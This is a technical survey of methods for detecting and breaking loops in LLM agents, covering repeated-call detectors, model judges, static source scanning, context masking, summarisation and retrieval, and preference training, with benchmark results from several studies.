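A step limit stops a looping agent only after it has used every step, but a loop detector can stop it sooner. Most detectors work while the agent is running, either by counting identical tool calls or by having a model read the record of its recent steps. Developers can also search a program's source code for missing limits before running it.

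### Counting identical calls

The coding agent Crush has one of the simplest detectors. Its code, in *loop_detection.go*, works as follows:

1. It joins the name, input and output of every tool call in a step and computes a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same.
2. It counts how often each hash occurs in the latest ten steps.
3. It reports a loop if any hash occurs more than five times.

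The alarm therefore goes off only if the agent gets the same result from the same call at least six times, and never before step 10. An agent that alternates between two calls never triggers it, because each call appears only five times in any ten steps.

OpenHands has a separate rule for alternation. OpenHands' *Stuck Detector*, a page of the coding agent's documentation, lists five patterns:

- the same action with the same result, four times
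- the same action ending in an error, three times
- three messages in a row from the agent, with no user input or progress
- two pairs of action and result that alternate for six cycles
- repeated errors about a full context window

The detector is on by default, checks only events since the user's last message, and can halt the run. When comparing events, it ignores event numbers and timestamps but includes the agent's stated reasoning as well as its command. An agent that repeats a command but gives a new reason each time might therefore not trigger the rule.

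Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, uses three checks to detect loops (Google, 2025). One counts repeated tool calls, another looks for repeated chunks of text in the model's output, and a third periodically asks a model whether the run is stuck. According to a comment in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, part of another project that copied the approach, the tool-call check looks for consecutive calls with the same name and arguments, whatever they return. The first time it detects a loop, it adds a message advising the model to reconsider, and the second time, it stops the run.

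### Three detectors on one trace

Suppose an agent makes 14 calls while three detectors log what they find without interfering. The strict test, from Chen and colleagues, flags any call that repeats an earlier one and gets the same result. The OpenHands rule flags four identical call-result pairs. The third detector, like the one in Gemini CLI, ignores results, and in this example it flags five identical calls in a row.

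| Steps | Agent's calls | Results | Strict test | OpenHands rule | Five calls in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Prints the build log | New lines each time | No alarm (correct) | No alarm (correct) | False alarm at step 5 |
| 6–10 | Searches the code for `parse_date` | "No matches" each time | Caught at step 7 | Caught at step 9 | Caught at step 10 |
| 11–14 | Runs the same search, written in four new ways | "No matches" each time | Missed | Missed | Missed |

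Ignoring results causes the false alarm on the build log, but it can also help catch loops. If the search tool reported how long each search took, the results would differ slightly, so the strict test and the OpenHands rule would miss the loop in steps 6 to 10. The detector that ignores results would still catch it.

Some harnesses remove such details before comparing results. The detector in OpenClaw, an agent platform, ignores a shell command's duration, process number, session number and working directory, according to the platform's *Tool-loop detection* documentation. OpenRouter's *Doom-loop detection* describes a similar feature, in a toolkit for building agents, that lets developers choose which inputs have to match. The detector can then catch repeated calls that differ only in their time stamps, but OpenRouter says it still misses text that the model has reworded.

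OpenRouter also counts identical calls made in the same turn as one, because the model had not yet seen any of the results, so only repeats in later turns extend the count. Calling a different tool in between doesn't reset the count, but calling the same tool with different inputs does, so an agent that alternates between reading two files with the same tool would never build up a count.

### Choosing a threshold

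OpenClaw's default settings allow many more repeats than those of OpenHands. It warns the agent after 10 repeats, blocks the call after 20 if the results are also identical, and has a final cut-off at 30. These thresholds would probably miss most loops in the CodeGym tests, where looping runs by Qwen3-8B with summarised histories averaged 6.5 repeated calls.

Even these rules are off by default. OpenClaw recommends them for smaller models and says the most capable ones rarely need them. According to the koda_core comment, Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection at all, but an outside developer wrote that comment.

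One reason to switch a detector off is that a larger share of its alarms are false when loops are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of looping runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 29% of runs loop, 88% of its alarms are correct, but if only 2% loop, 27% are correct, and most of the runs it stops were not looping.

OpenClaw does leave one check on by default. When the context overflows, the harness compacts it and tries again. If the next three tool calls are identical and return identical results, OpenClaw ends the run, on the grounds that compaction did not break the loop. The low threshold is less risky here because the check applies only to the first few calls after an overflow.

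### False alarms in use

Users have reported false alarms from several kinds of detector. According to a reply in *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, cut off a network address written in binary because it contained a long run of zeros. In *How to disable loop detection?*, a user complained that Cursor had stopped an agent playing a game from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. Games can require the same move many times. LyalinDotCom reported that a slow search through many files set off Gemini CLI's loop warning even though it was running normally.

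Google's Gemini CLI doesn't check for repeated text inside code blocks, since code often contains similar lines. It later gained a setting that turns loop detection off, for users whose productive repetition the detector kept flagging.

Such reports identify kinds of error but don't show how common they are. The documentation for OpenHands, OpenClaw and OpenRouter gives no error rates. Chen and colleagues came close to testing competing rules when they compared five kinds of repetition in the same runs. They measured how often each pattern occurred and how often those runs failed, but nobody labelled the individual repeats as useful or wasteful.

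### Asking a model whether the agent is stuck

A model can recognise reworded repetition that a hash would miss. It can also mistake ordinary work for a loop, as Gemini CLI's judge did when agents made similar edits to many files. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, a change to the agent's code, traced the errors to four causes:

- The judge received the recent steps but not the user's request, so it couldn't tell that the user had asked for the same edit in every file.
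- Its instructions were vague about how much repetition was too much.
- They also didn't tell it to compare arguments, so edits to different files looked like repeats of the same call.
- It began checking at turn 30 and then, by default, checked every three turns.

The revised judge receives the original request, along with instructions to compare file names, line numbers and content. It starts at turn 40 and by default checks every ten turns.

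Checking less often gives the judge fewer chances to raise a false alarm. At the default intervals, a 100-turn run would have had 24 checks before the change and 7 after it. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would fall from 38% to 13%. Checks of the same run aren't independent, though, because a judge that misinterprets the task may make the same mistake every time. Less frequent checks also mean that a real loop can run longer before the judge reviews it.

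The tests added with the change confirm that the request reaches the judge. They don't measure how often the judge's verdicts are right, so the size of the improvement is unknown. An automated review also warned that passing the user's text to the judge could allow prompt injection, and SandyTao520 added tags to separate that text from the judge's instructions.

### CANDID: a rule, a judge and new actions

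An agent that operates a screen may click a few pixels away on each attempt, so exact matching misses the repetition. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) combines a looser rule with a model judge and tests the system on small open models that control a desktop from screenshots.

The rule compares each proposed action with the previous five. A click counts as repetition if it would be the third within a distance of 80, presumably in pixels, so clicks at (400, 300), (430, 310) and (415, 290) would trigger the rule. A third scroll or a third wait would also trigger it. Typed text and key presses have to match exactly, because their content matters. Another version of the rule looks for repeating cycles of two to four actions.

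When the rule fires, the agent's own model receives the task, the current screenshot, the recent actions and the proposed one, and judges whether the run is stuck. The prompt doesn't mention which rule fired, to avoid biasing the answer. If the model confirms the loop, the harness samples four new actions, with notes on what to avoid and which direction to try. It discards any that match the repeated pattern, and the model chooses from the rest. In one case, an agent that kept pressing Enter on a licence screen typed "n" instead.

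CANDID also has a completion check, which accepts an agent's claim to be finished only if every valid sample agrees. Lee and Choi chose the controls for each model based on its behaviour in trial runs. The table shows average success over five runs of 361 OSWorld tasks.

| Model | Controls used | 50-step limit | 100-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Loop recovery | 32.8% → 34.8% | 33.4% → 35.4% |
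| Qwen3-VL-30B | Loop recovery and completion check | 35.3% → 38.8% | 35.4% → 39.7% |
| OpenCUA-7B | Completion check | 27.2% → 31.1% | 26.1% → 30.6% |

The gains range from 2.0 to 4.5 points, but the largest came from a model that used no loop detection. The one model with loop recovery alone gained about 2 points. The full system added 10% to the running time of Qwen3-VL-30B with a 50-step limit.

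The results don't show that grouping nearby clicks helped. When Lee and Choi required an exact match of coordinates, Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on 36.9% of tasks, more than with the standard tolerance. They suggest that such differences may be random variation between runs. Acting too early, however, seemed to lower success. When the rule fired at the second similar action instead of the third, the success rate fell to 33.0%, almost the same as with no detector, probably because the system interrupted useful repetition. Waiting for a fourth or fifth similar action made little difference.

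With Qwen3-VL-30B, loop recovery started on 27% of all steps. Each time, the harness requested four different actions, but in 43% of cases it rejected all four as invalid or too similar and let the original action go ahead.

Lee and Choi also compared interventions with final outcomes. The agent succeeded in 26 of the 174 tasks where loop recovery changed at least one action, and in 8 of the 18 where loop recovery started but changed nothing. The system intervenes most when a task is already going badly, so the lower success rate doesn't mean the changes did harm. The comparison also can't give a false-alarm rate, because OSWorld has no labels for whether an individual intervention was right.

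### Searching source code for missing limits

All these detectors need some repetition before they can act. A fall in the entropy of an agent's actions might give an earlier warning, but it too requires a running agent. IAL-Scan, the tool that Hou and colleagues used for their survey of published agent projects, works on the source code alone:

1. It lists the program's loops, retries, model and tool calls, additions to the message history, and possible limits.
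2. It adds connections that a framework creates behind the scenes. For example, a workflow may pass from one step to another without a direct call in the code.
3. It combines these into a graph and finds cycles, which are sets of steps that can lead back to where they started.
4. It keeps the cycles that can repeat costly operations, such as model calls, or keep adding to stored text.
5. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.
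6. GPT-5.5 reviews the remaining candidates and may discard some, but can't add new ones.

IAL-Scan checks whether a loop has a limit, not just whether it can exit. The web-search function in bisheng can exit when the model stops requesting tools, but IAL-Scan doesn't count this as a limit because it depends on the model's output. A limit in the wrong place doesn't bound the run either. For example, an agent may be limited to ten turns while an outer loop can call it again indefinitely.

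The scan produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 reviewed them and kept 74, of which people confirmed 68 as faults, a precision of 91.9%. Without the model's review, precision would have been only 20%. But the review is the least stable part of the process. Two repeat runs on the same 340 candidates kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed faults. With GPT-5.4-mini as the reviewer, the tool reported 136 cases but kept only 41 of the confirmed faults.

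In all six false alarms, the cycle was real but had a limit that IAL-Scan failed to connect to it. One program relied on its framework's default limit of three iterations, and others kept their counters outside the loop.

The number of missed faults is less certain. In the same 264 projects, Codex or a directly prompted GPT-5.5 flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not, and seven of these were faults. IAL-Scan therefore found 68 of the 75 known faults, or 91%. The true share could be lower, because nobody checked for missed faults in the other 6,285 projects, where IAL-Scan had found no candidates.

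Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed faults, raised 140 alerts in total, and hit a time limit or error in 75 projects. The comparison favours IAL-Scan, since the 68 faults were the ones it had already found. Still, IAL-Scan used about 4,200 tokens per project, while Codex used about 142,000.

### Blocking a call without changing the agent

An accurate detector can still leave the agent stuck. On CodeGym, Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that returned the earlier result with a warning instead of running a repeated call. The agent was Qwen3-8B, with summaries at 4,096 tokens.

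| Measure | No blocker | Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the agent requested a call it had already run | 69.8% | 71.3% |
| Such requests per task | 5.29 | 4.77 |
| Runs with a loop among the executed calls | 57.3% | 5.7% |
| Steps per task | 15.0 | 14.7 |
| Tokens per task | 23,900 | 24,900 |
| Tasks solved | 25.1% | 25.3% |

With the blocker, the agent still requested repeats in about as many tasks as before, and the number of tasks it solved didn't rise by more than chance could explain. Counting only executed calls would miss this, because by that measure the blocker removed nine-tenths of the loops. The blocker did stop repeated calls from running, which matters if a tool is slow or sends messages to people, but it didn't reduce the model's computation because the model still had to write out every refused call.

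Refusal may not help because it doesn't identify the missing step. In the server search, adding a warning to the same position would still not prompt the agent to mark the server as visited.

A blocker also has to act before the call runs, so it can't check whether the result would be new. In 39.2% of the runs with summaries, Qwen3-8B repeated a call and got a different result. Returning the old result in those cases could hide a change that mattered for the agent's task.

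Written advice did little better. When a harness responded to stuck runs with Reflexion, a method in which the model criticises its own attempt, Qwen3-8B still looped in 55.3% of runs and solved 24.3% of tasks. Lee and Choi found that Qwen3-VL-30B repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time after a written warning. Warnings raised its success rate on OSWorld from 35.3% to 37.0%. With CANDID it reached 38.8%, though that figure includes the benefit of CANDID's completion check.

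Blocking alone may prolong a run, because a model can keep issuing the blocked call for as long as the harness allows. OpenRouter therefore advises developers to set a limit that ends the run. It also offers to hand the next turn to a stronger model before returning to the cheaper one, but it doesn't report how often this gets an agent out of a loop.

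## Trials of memory management and training

Blocking a repeated call leaves the agent's context and habits largely unchanged, so it often tries the call again. Other remedies either change the text that the model reads before its next action or train the model to respond differently to the same text.

Methods that alter the text differ mainly in what they take out.

| Method | What leaves the context | What the agent may lose |
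|---|---|---|
| Hiding old tool output | Results older than a set number of turns | Exact values and file contents |
| Selective removal | Items that a model judges to be finished with | Details that matter later than expected |
| Retrieval | Everything but the latest steps and the closest matches | Facts worded unlike the current request |
| Notes | The steps behind each note | Whatever the agent didn't write down |
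| Summaries | Older or all past steps | The detail and order of recent events |
| Dropping the assistant's messages | The model's replies, tool calls and results | Any work the user hasn't restated |
| A fresh context for each subtask | All earlier subtasks, apart from a handover | The reasons behind earlier choices |

### Hiding old tool output

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complexity Trap* that tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. Their simplest remedy, observation masking, replaces each tool result older than ten turns with a short placeholder but keeps all the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Anthropic's developer platform has a similar feature that clears old tool results.

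At that ratio, the agent in the earlier example, which adds 1,700 tokens per step, would keep about 270 tokens from each old step. After 100 steps, its context would hold about 44,000 tokens instead of 173,000. Masking slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because the reasoning and calls still accumulate.

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking with two alternatives, keeping the full history and summarizing it, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The summaries covered 21 turns at a time, and the latest ten turns stayed in full.

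| Model | Solved: full history | Solved: masking | Solved: summaries | Cost per task: full, masking, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12, $0.55, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51, $0.46, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29, $0.61, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41, $0.18, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56, $0.24, $0.25 |

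In four of the five cases, both methods cut costs by 40% to 60%. Most differences in success rate could be due to chance. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, where the agent solved significantly fewer tasks with either method than with its full history, although the study concludes that neither method significantly reduced success.

Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries, 50 with full history and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop. The agent might also be recovering details that the summary left out, as the AppWorld agents did. By contrast, Qwen3-32B's runs were 13% longer with masking than with full history.

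Masking should protect against some repeats, because the agent can still see that it has made a call. But if it needs the result again, it has to repeat the call, and *CliffCompaction* found several extra file rereads per task with methods that discard old output. *The Complexity Trap* doesn't give loop rates. Chen and colleagues ran a related test, varying the record of a call at 150 looping points. Qwen3-8B repeated the call 18.9% of the time when it could see the returned value without any mention of the call, 15.3% with the full record, and 43.3% with no record. They didn't test a call shown without its value, which is what masking leaves.

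The right number of turns to keep depends on the harness. When the same team moved masking to OpenHands, keeping ten turns made results much worse, and the team had to keep 58 to match the results of summarizing. They think this is because SWE-agent deletes retries that follow a syntax error, while OpenHands keeps them. If half the latest ten turns are failed retries, the agent sees only five useful results. Clutter therefore makes masking riskier, and removing failed retries first may allow a shorter window.

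Combining masking with summaries did slightly better than either method alone. The harness masked old results but summarised only once 43 further turns had built up. With Qwen3-Coder 480B on 50 tasks, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. The success rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than with full history, a difference of about one task. The original, shorter interval between summaries raised the cost instead.

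### Choosing what to remove

A fixed rule based on age can remove an old result that holds the only copy of a link. *Self-GC* (Hao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second model to choose what to shrink. The harness labels every user turn and tool result. The second model reads the labelled history and, for each item it selects, proposes deleting it, keeping only the beginning and end of repetitive text, or moving the exact text to storage and leaving a pointer. The harness tests the plan on a copy of the context before applying it.

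The method was tested on recorded sessions from a working product. GPT-5.5 compared what was left in the context with what happened next in each session and judged whether anything needed later would have been missing.

| Method | 33 hard sessions: text removed | Unaffected | 332 sessions: text removed | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest turns first | 63.5% | 66.7% | 40.2% | 87.5% |
| Delete tool output | 67.9% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 77.7% |
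| Shorten, then delete tool output | 61.9% | 54.5% | 47.8% | 80.1% |
| Oldest turns and tool output | 69.9% | 57.6% | 46.3% | 83.7% |
| Self-GC | 44.0% | 84.8% | 31.5% | 92.8% |

Self-GC did the least harm, but it also removed the least text, and a method that removed nothing would score 100%. The methods weren't compared at equal amounts of removal, so the results don't show whether Self-GC made better choices about what to remove or simply removed less. On the hard sessions, Self-GC and the best fixed rule also differed by only five sessions (28 against 23). The measure counts only losses, so it can't detect any benefit from removing pollution, and no agent reran the tasks.

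The fixed rules failed in different types of session. Deleting tool output did relatively well in data-analysis sessions because the agent could rerun queries. Removing the oldest turns was safer in document and coding sessions because a short tool result often held the only copy of an identifier or a table value.

Editing the context also adds a cost that token counts don't show, because it breaks prompt caching. Lindenbauer and colleagues note that some providers charge a tenth of the normal price for cached text. If a harness cuts 40,000 tokens from near the start of a 100,000-token context, the next call has to process the remaining 60,000 at full price, which costs as much as six calls on the uncut, cached context. Each later call saves only as much as 4,000 full-price tokens would cost. The edit therefore pays for itself on the 14th call after the cut, not counting the cost of deciding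 what to cut.

Self-GC therefore waits for a natural break in the work unless the expected cut is more than 30% of the text. In the live product, it reduced the main agent's average input by 10% to 15% during the day, a figure that excludes the second model's calls.

### Retrieval and running notes

Retrieval keeps the whole history outside the context and brings back the parts that seem relevant. On CodeGym, it was among the better methods for reducing loops. With retrieval, Qwen3-8B looped in 42.7% of runs and solved 27.7% of tasks, compared with 57.3% and 25.1% with standard summaries.

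Retrieval did far worse in *CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B on AppWorld, office tasks from OfficeBench, and the telecom part of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Retrieval here meant keeping the latest step and the four earlier steps whose text best matched the request. The table shows average success across the three models.

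| Method | AppWorld | OfficeBench | τ²-bench Telecom | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.2% | 60.4% | 72.5% | 62.4% |
| Latest five steps | 48.4% | 55.4% | 73.3% | 59.1% |
| Retrieval | 28.2% | 45.3% | 50.0% | 41.1% |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes less informative words) | 35.9% | 59.3% | 69.2% | 54.8% |
| SWE-Pruner (deletes text unrelated to the agent's stated focus) | 72.2% | 62.1% | 72.5% | 69.0% |
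| CarryOn | 78.8% | 67.4% | 80.8% | 75.7% |

Keeping the latest five steps beat retrieval by wording in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Matching by wording can miss records the agent needs. For example, an agent that has to pay a coworker may need a card number from twenty steps ago, but the record of that card may share few words with the request. This kind of retrieval also gives the agent no continuous account of what it has just done.

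CarryOn addresses the two problems separately. The agent keeps a note of at most 128 tokens that lists finished work, remaining work, the next step, whether the user expects an answer, and the app functions it has looked up. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters then scores fragments of old tool results by how useful they seem for the current step. Li and colleagues trained this model on successful runs, where the positive examples were fragments that the agent later relied on. The harness fills a fixed budget with the highest-scoring fragments and temporarily adds any others that the model predicts the next action will use. It keeps the remaining fragments in storage, and in 40.2% of runs at least one fragment was removed and later restored.

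The note seems to matter more than the learned choice of fragments. With Claude on AppWorld, success fell from 79.8% to 66.1% without the note. When the harness kept the note but filled the budget with the newest fragments, success fell only to 76.2%, a difference of six tasks out of 168. Limiting the note to 64, 128 and 256 tokens gave 130, 134 and 131 successes, so a bigger note didn't help. All these figures are from single runs.

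The full-history baseline may also be unusually weak. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 43.5% of the AppWorld tasks with its full history. Min and colleagues found that MiniMax-M3 solved 85.7% of the same 168 tasks in a different harness. Part of CarryOn's gain over full history may therefore come from how its test harness presented the history.

The savings varied just as much. Li and colleagues measured resource use per successful task by averaging model calls and tokens, relative to full history. For Qwen on OfficeBench, CarryOn matched full history's success rate with 48% of the resource use. On AppWorld, it raised Qwen's success rate from 65.5% to 84.5% but used 63% more resources per successful task.

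### Tuning the summary prompt

Min and colleagues kept ordinary summaries and improved the instructions for writing them. Their method, TRACE, judges a summary by what the agent does next. It works as follows:

1. The harness runs the agent for a few steps from the context before an AppWorld compaction and, separately, from a candidate summary, as in their tests of ordinary summaries.
2. It counts the actions in each continuation that fail or repeat an earlier call.
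3. It does this for three candidate summaries at each of 12 compactions and keeps the best and worst of each three.
4. A model reads these 12 pairs, along with the original instructions and the agent's system prompt, and writes five new sets of instructions.
5. The researchers run each set twice on separate development tasks and choose the one with the most tasks solved both times.

If *G* is the number of failed or repeated actions in a continuation, the burden of a summary *s* is

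$$\Delta G(s) = E[G \text{ after the summary}] - E[G \text{ before it}]$$

If an agent averages 0.4 such actions when working from the earlier context and 1.1 when working from the summary, the burden is 0.7. Subtracting the first average accounts for the mistakes an agent would make whatever it read.

Step 4 needed the agent's system prompt, which explained that variables survive a compaction. In early trials without it, the model saw a summary with a wrong variable name and concluded that compaction erases variables.

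| AppWorld test tasks, 4,096-token budget | Average success | Solved in both of two runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3, full history | 85.7% | 77.4% | 94.0% |
| MiniMax-M3, best other compression method | 71.4% | 59.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax-M3, TRACE | 77.1% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, full history | 82.7% | 73.8% | 91.7% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, TRACE | 84.5% | 79.2% | 89.9% |

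For MiniMax-M3, TRACE recovered about 40% of the success lost with summaries. On hard tasks, runs with TRACE took about as many steps as runs with full history, but their largest context was less than half the size. The same instructions worked even better for Kimi, which was not involved in writing them. Kimi still succeeded less often on hard tasks with TRACE than with full history (72.2% against 77.8%).

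TRACE may have done better because it scores summaries at each compaction. ACON, which revises the instructions by comparing whole runs that succeeded and failed, reached only 62.5% with MiniMax-M3. A run can fail for reasons unrelated to its summaries, so whole runs give a noisier signal. But Min and colleagues both tuned and tested TRACE on AppWorld. Also, the count in step 2 can't detect a summary that leads the agent to a wrong answer without an error or repeat.

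### Dropping the assistant's messages

A more drastic remedy is to remove from the context everything the model has written. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) examines when this works. If the user's messages specify the whole task, the model loses nothing it needs, and its early misunderstandings can no longer mislead it. But the model will lack information it needs if the next step depends on a draft, decision or tool result that was removed.

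The study proposes a less drastic alternative called AC3. Before the assistant replies, a separate model, the analyser, reads only the user's messages and any system instructions, and writes a specification of the task. It then compares the assistant's earlier work with the specification and lists what was right and wrong. Finally, the harness edits the context in one of three ways:

- Augment adds the analysis and leaves the conversation in place.
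- Reset replaces the conversation with the specification and the work that the analyser judged correct.
- Rewrite has a model restructure the conversation around the specification.

A cautious version, Gated Reset, skips the earliest turns and allows at most three resets.

The first test used Lost in Conversation, a benchmark that splits a complete question into pieces and reveals them to the model one at a time, so the user's messages together contain all the information needed. On all 107 database questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1% with the full conversation, 69.2% without the assistant's messages and 75.7% with Reset. On 100 coding problems, Reset raised accuracy from 83.0% to 92.0%. The gains were larger on questions chosen because the model usually failed them, but choosing questions this way exaggerates any improvement. On maths problems, some of the gain may have come from the analyser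 solving the problem, since 47% of its outputs in one set of tests already contained the answer.

Shortening the conversation did not produce this gain. When a model summarised the database conversations faithfully, accuracy was between 47.7% and 53.3%, slightly lower than with the full conversation. The summaries kept the assistant's mistakes, and the researchers found no mention of an error in the 340 they checked.

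Tool use gave the opposite result. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, an agent diagnoses a customer's phone problem, and the results of its checks appear only in the assistant's side of the record. The researchers ran 19 tasks three times with each of three models.

| Context | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 68.4% | 70.2% | 78.9% |
| Without the assistant's messages | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
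| AC3, Augment | 47.4% | 50.9% | 57.9% |
| AC3, Gated Reset | 57.9% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| AC3, Rewrite | 47.4% | 57.9% | 66.7% |

Without its earlier messages, which had been the source of pollution, the agent got stuck in a loop, repeating its checks until it ran out of steps. None of the AC3 versions beat the full conversation. Gated Reset came closest, and its shortfall of 7 to 12 points could be due to chance. Augment was significantly worse for all three models. With GPT-5.4, Augment had scored 84.2% in an earlier single run, compared with 47.4% over three runs. Many of the single-run results for other methods could be equally misleading.

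Reset and Gated Reset had mixed results. In simulated collaborations on maths and coding, Reset and the alternatives differed by at most three problems out of 40. On real conversations from WildChat, GPT-5-mini preferred replies written after Gated Reset to those written with the full conversation 83.8% of the time. But in one check, three other judges preferred replies written without the assistant's earlier messages in context to those written after Reset.

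The assistant's messages could pollute the analyser's context too. When the analyser could see them while writing the specification, Augment's accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on maths, from 53% to 11% on code, and from 32% to 8% on database questions. The maths and code scores were lower than with no analyser (60% and 16%). Telling the analyser to ignore the assistant's reasoning did not fix this, so the researchers withheld the messages. These are single trials on about 20 questions each, but they are consistent with the failure of the second copy of Gemini in the Pokémon run.

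AC3 also doesn't single out the harmful passages, although it makes two or three extra model calls for every turn it analyses. The researchers planted a false statement in 126 conversations, and Reset removed it from 123. But of 66 natural passages that they could check, Reset kept only five and removed every one that had been helping the model. Most passages made little difference when the researchers removed them one at a time, and a minority caused most of the harm. A method that could find that minority would not need to throw away the agent's tool results.

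### A fresh context for each subtask

An agent can keep its tool results without keeping every step that led to them. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides a task among three roles. A manager chooses the next subtask and sets the conditions for finishing it, and an executor carries it out in a new context. An auditor then checks what the executor actually did, using access that lets it inspect the files and screen but not change them. The harness discards the executor's steps and passes on only the auditor's findings.

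| Test | Model | Claude Code alone | With the three roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (tasks across several interfaces) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Part of OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 34.3% |

On WeaveBench this is a gain of 33 tasks out of 114. These comparisons introduce fresh contexts and audits together, so they can't establish how much each contributed. There is good reason to expect the audits to help, because a fresh context alone would not have corrected the wrong values that Pakhomov and colleagues found in finished plans.

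The audit also gives each executor a list of what is done, what remains and what the auditor could not confirm, which a plain restart does not. The method depends on the auditor noticing the right things and on the result being checkable. The quality of a literature search, for example, is harder to confirm than a failed test.

### False feedback as a loop breaker

Randomness can also interrupt a loop. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave models a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that lock one another in a hidden pattern. The agent had 20 moves to free one particular part. On a real robot controlled by OpenAI's o1, the final success rate was 80% with either camera images or an exact description of the parts. The robot reached that rate after 11 moves with images and 15 with the exact description, even though o1 often misread the images.

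A simulation with GPT-4o tested whether the misreadings helped by having the harness sometimes report the opposite of what a move had done. With accurate reports, the model solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials. Success peaked at about 66% when 40% of the reports were false, and fell again when more of them were. Looping became less common and then more common as false reports increased. About 80% of trials contained a repeated sequence of three or more moves when reports were accurate, and this share was roughly a quarter lower when 40% were false.

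A report that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 3% of the information in a reliable one. GPT-4o therefore did best when it learned almost nothing from its latest move, which suggests that it had been making poor use of accurate reports. Zenkri and Brock don't interpret the gain as better reasoning. With four parts and 20 moves, guessing with fewer repeats will often find the answer. Each noise level had only 30 trials, and both models are now old.

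False reports would be a bad way to stop most agents from looping. A coding agent that receives a false report that a test passed may stop looping but hand over broken code. Sampling from a wider range of actions adds variety without putting false statements in the record.

### Training on the agent's own loops

Changing the context can't fully solve the problem if the model ignores what it can see, as Qwen3-8B often did on CodeGym. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the model itself, with a method called DeLoop that needs no human labels and no knowledge of the right answers:

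1. The agent works through training tasks with summarised histories.
2. The strict test flags each repeat, which becomes the rejected answer.
3. The program looks further along the same run for the first action that is different and isn't itself a repeat. This becomes the chosen answer.
4. It pairs both answers with the context in which the agent made the repeated call. If the agent never breaks out of the loop, there is no pair.
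5. Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

In the server search, the rejected answer is the repeated search, and the chosen one is the later call that marks the server as visited. The run can supply a pair even if it eventually fails. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers collected 8,000 pairs.

Step 5 uses direct preference optimisation, a common way of training a model on pairs of answers. For a context *x*, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it minimises

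$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ (set to 0.05) controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls if the chosen answer becomes more likely, but also if the rejected answer merely becomes less likely.

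| Model | Loop rate | Success | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 | 23,900 → 12,700 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 | 8,000 → 5,800 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 | 13,300 → 8,600 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 | 11,400 → 8,100 |

The rejected answers accounted for most of the improvement. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only to imitate the chosen answers, it still looped in 37.7% of runs, and its success rate fell to 21.3%. Penalising repeats during reinforcement learning, without any chosen answers, lowered the loop rate to 15.0%.

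The trained model still repeated some calls, but 69.8% of these repeats returned something new, up from 29.9% before training. When the researchers deleted the record of a call, the trained model repeated the call 15.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the original. It had no record of the call to consult, so training must also have made it less inclined to make the call at all.

### Fewer loops without more success

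Training barely changed Qwen3-8B's success, and a test at 250 points where the model had looped helps to explain why. The trained model repeated the call at 6.0% of these points, compared with 15.6% for the original model. But it was no more likely to take the action that had broken the loop in the recorded run (19.2%, compared with 20.8%). It submitted a final answer much more often (24.0%, compared with 3.6%).

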